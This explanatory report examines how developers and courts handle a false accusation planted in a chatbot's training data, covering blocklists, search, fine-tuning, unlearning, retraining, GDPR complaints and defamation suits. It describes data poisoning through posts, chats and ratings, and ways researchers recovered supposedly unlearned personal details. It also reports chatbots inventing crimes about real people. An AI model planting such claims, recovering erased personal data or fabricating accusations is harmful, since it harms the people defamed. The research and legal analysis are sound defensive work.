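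The training-data summaries that the EU requires add a little information. They follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, each summary gives the amount of data as a broad range, the date when collection ended, and yes-or-no answers about the kinds of source. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that providers may disclose more than this minimum.

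The collection date helps Orrel compare versions, but she can't tell from any of these details whether a particular post or chat was in the data.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026, despite an exhaustive search. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported on 39. There is no central register, and the lab's researchers had found some of the summaries, including Google's and Anthropic's, almost by accident. The lab has since given Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, and was still assessing the one for Claude Opus 5.5.

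Regulators can find out more than the public can. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A regulator could in principle ask a developer where a claim about Orrel came from, but the developer could answer only if it had kept the records.

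## Correcting a planted claim

If tests confirm that a chatbot's model has learned the accusation against Orrel, the developer can hide the claim from users, put better information in the prompt, change the model, or train a new one without the false posts. The first two remedies are the quickest, but they leave the claim in the weights. Training a new model is the most reliable remedy, but it takes the longest.

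| Remedy | What it changes | How the claim could return | Risk to people with the same name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name or claim | What users see | A product without the filter, or wording the filter misses | The chatbot may refuse to discuss any of them |
| Correcting through search | What is in the prompt | Search is off, or finds the false posts | Search may find the wrong person |
| Training on corrections | The weights | Further training, or questions the corrections didn't cover | The model may deny another person's real conviction |
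| Editing or unlearning | The weights | Further training, compression, or related facts | The model may lose true facts about them |
| Removing the data and retraining | The next model | Copies the filter missed, or new posts | The filter may remove accurate pages about them |

### Blocking a name or claim

A blocking filter is a separate program that checks what users type and what the model writes. If it finds a listed name or claim, the chatbot withholds the answer.

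In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that a few names ended their conversations with an error message. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery that he had exposed. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter and suggests that Hood's name was probably the first on it. The filter was hard to get around in the app. According to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*, even asking ChatGPT to reverse a backwards spelling of "David Mayer" failed. But Willison (2024) noted that the filter didn't affect OpenAI's API, so a business using the same models could still have received the false claims.

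Nobody outside OpenAI seemed to know which David Mayer the filter was for, and it blocked all of them. OpenAI soon lifted that block, but TechSpot listed five other names that still triggered the error. Blocking "Daniel Hale" to protect the dentist would also stop people from asking about the builder. Orrel's clients might well find an error message suspicious.

OpenAI has since developed narrower tools, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators described in a joint report in May 2026. When someone asks for a correction, OpenAI checks whether the model produces the claim and whether the claim is false. It may then try to fine-tune the model, and if that doesn't work, it can put the person's name on a blocklist. It can also block one false detail about a public figure while leaving the accurate ones. Blocking a single detail would suit Orrel better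 than blocking her name, but the regulators mention this option only for public figures, whom OpenAI generally identifies by their Wikipedia pages.

A filter for one claim must also recognise rewordings such as "she stole from her clients". No one seems to have published how often OpenAI's filter misses such rewordings.

OpenAI won't correct or block anything unless it can verify that the information concerns the person asking. The dentist Daniel Hale might get no help, because OpenAI can't easily tell whether a sentence about "Daniel Hale" refers to him.

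### Correcting through search

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that, after a correction request, it can also nudge ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks about the person concerned. The pages it finds can outweigh what the model learned in training.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that search reduces errors. When GPT-5-Thinking wrote short biographies of notable people, its error rate was 1.0% with browsing and 3.7% without. But most of those errors were not planted claims. A search for Orrel would also find far less information than a search for a notable person, and might return the malicious posts.

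The federal regulator accepted search, together with OpenAI's other measures, as adequate for correcting personal information. That seems optimistic for a planted claim, since search could give the chatbot a source to cite for the accusation. Orrel could publish a carefully worded correction for the chatbot to find, but that wouldn't help if a client used the model with search turned off.

### Training on corrections

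A developer can correct the model itself by training it on questions about Orrel with accurate answers. Asking the same questions afterwards may not be enough to test the correction. Tian and Rizoiu's small models passed that test, but their decisions that depended on the corrected facts were still nearly random. The Canadian regulators accept that it may be "difficult, or almost impossible" for OpenAI to guarantee that a false statement never reappears.

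Correcting a claim about one person can also make a model wrong about another person with the same name. Suppose a developer corrects a false claim about a dentist by training a model on the sentence "Daniel Hale has no criminal convictions". The model may then deny the real conviction of a builder who is also called Daniel Hale. Including the dentist's profession and town in every training example should reduce this risk, though no one appears to have measured by how much.

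### Editing or unlearning the fact

Fact editing makes a targeted change to a model's weights so that it answers differently when asked about a name. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) uses the technique to make a model give uncertain or empty answers to any question about a chosen person, such as the actor Jackie Chan. For Orrel, this would remove both the accusation and the true information about her practice.

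Unlearning tries to make the model behave as if it had never trained on certain texts. Many methods run training in reverse, raising the loss on those texts instead of lowering it. In one common version, training increases this score:

score = average loss on texts to forget − λ × average loss on texts to keep

The constant λ sets the importance of preserving other knowledge. Without the second term, the easiest way to raise the score would be to ruin the model.

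The best recent evidence on personal facts comes from Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They trained two models to memorize the postcodes, birth years, blood types and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of these details and tried to recover them.

After one kind of reverse training, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But the training had made the correct letters and digits the model's least likely choices, so the researchers recovered about 97% of the postcodes by picking the least likely permitted character at each step. The test covered only five people, and the score gave partial credit for matching characters.

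Another method trained the model to reply with phrases like "I don't know". The researchers bypassed this by allowing only valid characters or values in the answer. The table shows error scores, where 0 means the researchers recovered everything.

| Detail | Error in ordinary answers | Error with only valid answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
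| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The model had mostly learned to decline. A method called negative preference optimization held up better, but a wider search still found traces of the details. The same techniques produced only guesses from a model the researchers had trained without the details.

These recoveries required direct access to the model's probabilities, which Orrel's clients don't have. That requirement does little to protect a secret postcode, because one expert could extract and publish it. But Orrel mainly needs ordinary clients not to see the accusation, so hiding it might be good enough for her if it stayed hidden.

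Unlearning may not remove a planted claim. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering supposedly forgotten knowledge through prompts alone, by emphasising the words that the model had relied on before unlearning. If the planted claim was about fraud, a client who asks specifically about fraud might accidentally recover it in a similar way.

Companies often compress models by storing weights with fewer digits, which makes them cheaper to run but can also undo unlearning. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and compression rounds to the nearest tenth, the weight becomes 0.5 either way, and the change disappears. But Hu and Tian's team found that compression alone recovered little of the personal data in their tests. Two newer methods, from *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), also withstood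 compression in their own papers' tests, and KUDA resisted the attack that emphasises key words.

It is harder to make a correction survive further training. In one test on questions about invented authors, *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting the right things and keeping the rest, while seven other methods scored between 0.22 and 0.83. But BLADE's results still worsened when the researchers trained the model on the forgotten text again for a single pass. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this weakness to methods mainly changing the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which later training easily restores. Changing the weaker patterns worked better, though the tests concerned hazardous knowledge and dates rather than accusations. If the posts about Orrel stay online and enter the training data for the next update, the developer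 would be retraining its own model on the claim it had tried to remove.

A model may also infer a forgotten fact from others it retains. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, made forgetting more thorough by unlearning the supporting facts too. If some posts claim that Orrel went to prison and lost her licence, a model that has unlearned only the sentence about her conviction may still infer one from those claims.

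But the more a developer makes a model unlearn, the more accurate knowledge it puts at risk. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines a model made to unlearn that Paris is the capital of France. By one measure of how similar the weight changes were, the model also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Making a model unlearn a conviction for one Daniel Hale could plausibly also make it unlearn a true report about the other.

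Attackers might also abuse removal requests. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes how a burst of them could force so many updates that a model loses much of its general ability. Developers therefore have reason to check requests and handle them in batches, even if that makes Orrel wait.

### Deleting the data and training again

Deleting a conversation doesn't change a model already trained on it, because the model doesn't look the conversation up when it answers. Suppose a weight is 0.40 and training on a chat about Orrel raises it to 0.41. Training on later texts lowers it to 0.37. If the developer then deletes the chat, the weight stays at 0.37. Subtracting 0.01 wouldn't undo the chat's effect either, because the later adjustments would have been different without the chat. A real model has billions of weights, and OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it has no record of which data changed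 which weights.

Deleting a chat helps only if it happens before a model is trained on it. OpenAI said it deletes conversations within 30 days of a user closing an account, with some exceptions. It separates the chats it uses for training from users' accounts and keeps them for up to three years, so closing the account may not remove those copies. In any case, Orrel can't delete her enemy's chats.

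She can ask the developer to leave the false material out of the next model. The results from the model trained without the personal details suggest that this is the most complete remedy, but older versions may stay in use for months or years. The developer must also find every copy and rewording of the accusation, including any in text written by older models.

OpenAI now has a tool that masks personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in web pages and licensed data before training (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report*, 2026). Masking Orrel's name in the posts would protect her the same way removing it from chat logs would. But OpenAI keeps the unfiltered originals, so if a later filter works less well, the posts could enter the training data with her name in them.

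### The right to accurate data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and Britain kept the same principle after leaving the EU. Orrel could complain to a regulator without proving that the developer had been careless or that she had lost any clients.

The best-known test case concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. ChatGPT invented a story that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The privacy group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator in March 2025 and asked it to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission then took the lead. In late November 2026, noyb still listed the case as pending, so there is no ruling yet on whether OpenAI must correct the model itself.

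By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributed this to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web. This suggests that search can keep a false claim out of ChatGPT's answers, but the claim may still be in the model. In an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI had said that it could block certain prompts but not correct the data. That case, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, also went to Ireland and was still pending in late 2025.

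Warning users about errors probably isn't enough to comply with the GDPR's accuracy rule. According to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*, a task force of European regulators concluded that OpenAI's warnings did not satisfy it.

One settled case suggests what Orrel might get in practice. A person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used for training. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) says OpenAI had not indexed its training data by person. The company searched for the complainant's verified email address, found nothing, and promised to filter that person's verified data out of future training. The regulator closed the case after the complainant didn't reply to its last message. A search like this would miss posts that accuse Orrel by name without giving her email address.

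### Suing over the answer

American defamation law has so far been less promising. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its answer falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *AI One Year On*, gives three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient alone: the journalist could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a survey of such cases by the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, found no report of an appeal by 15 November 2026.

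OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn had argued that the company wasn't even negligent, because it worked hard to reduce errors and warned users about them. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case too weak to settle much, but says that if warnings are a complete defence, few such claims can succeed. Orrel would have a stronger case than Walters if clients had believed the accusation and cancelled their contracts. As a private person, she would also generally have to prove only negligence, not that the developer knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the risk.

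The activist Robby Starbuck's case against Google has gone further. He alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built in a bias against him, and says the chatbot generated statements to that effect. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory as a way to prove that Google acted with knowledge or recklessness. The chatbot's statements are poor evidence, since it can generate false claims about its own training as easily as about Starbuck. The judge decided only that it was too early to reject the theory. Starbuck had previously sued Meta over similar false claims, and they settled in August 2025.

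Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over an AI summary that falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River claims losses of $24.7 million in 2024. A federal court sent the case back to a state court in January 2026 because Google had missed a deadline, and we found no later ruling on the substance.

A German court has been more willing to hold a company responsible. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction over Google summaries that wrongly linked publishers to subscription scams. The court held Google directly liable (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). DW reports that the judges treated the summaries as new statements by Google because the AI had evaluated its sources and restated them in its own words. They also rejected the argument that users could check the links. Google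 said it would appeal, according to Security Management, so the ruling isn't final.

Orrel could find it difficult to bring a defamation claim under English law. Tedone points out that a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, which is hard when few people have seen an answer or its wording varies between users. The law is also unsettled on who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's statement.

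### If someone planted the claim

All these cases concern errors that AI systems appear to have made by themselves. For instance, *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results* explains that the AI in the Munich case had confused the publishers with other companies. If an enemy of Orrel's planted the accusation, she could also sue that person. A forum post that falsely calls her a fraudster can be defamatory even if no model learns it.

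This would also change the developer's position. The Context's *A German court ruled Google liable for what its AI Overviews say* (2026) reports that the Munich court worried victims would have no real recourse if Google escaped liability, because the websites Google drew on had never made the false statements. With a planted post, a website did make the statement, and a developer could argue that its chatbot merely passed it on. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google already says its summaries "reflect" information on the web. The Munich reasoning might still apply if the chatbot had restated the accusation in its own words. In the United States, a developer could also invoke Section 230, which generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. None of the American rulings above seems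 to settle whether that defense would work.

An attacker who used only chats and ratings would be harder to sue for publishing the accusation. Typing it to a chatbot may not count as telling another person, and a thumbs-up contains no words. Orrel would have to argue that the attacker used the model to deliver the accusation to her clients, and no court seems to have ruled on that theory.

Fault would be easier to prove against the attacker, who knew the accusation was invented. The developer probably didn't know, at least until Orrel complained. If she sends the developer the false answers and evidence that she has no conviction, and the chatbot keeps repeating the claim, the developer will have a harder time arguing that it took reasonable care. Ignoring obvious signs of a campaign, such as 200 new accounts all accusing the same surveyor, might also count against it.

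If Orrel sues the developer, she may only need to prove what the chatbot told her clients, that it was false, and whatever fault and harm the law requires. To hold the attacker responsible for the chatbot's answers, she would also have to connect those answers to the attacker's posts or chats. A lawsuit could force the developer to hand over training records that she couldn't otherwise see, but the developer may have destroyed the link between the chats and their author when it separated chats from accounts. Deleting the data could destroy the rest of the evidence, so before asking for deletion, Orrel should save the posts and the chatbot's answers, and ask the developer to keep a sealed copy of its records outside the training data.
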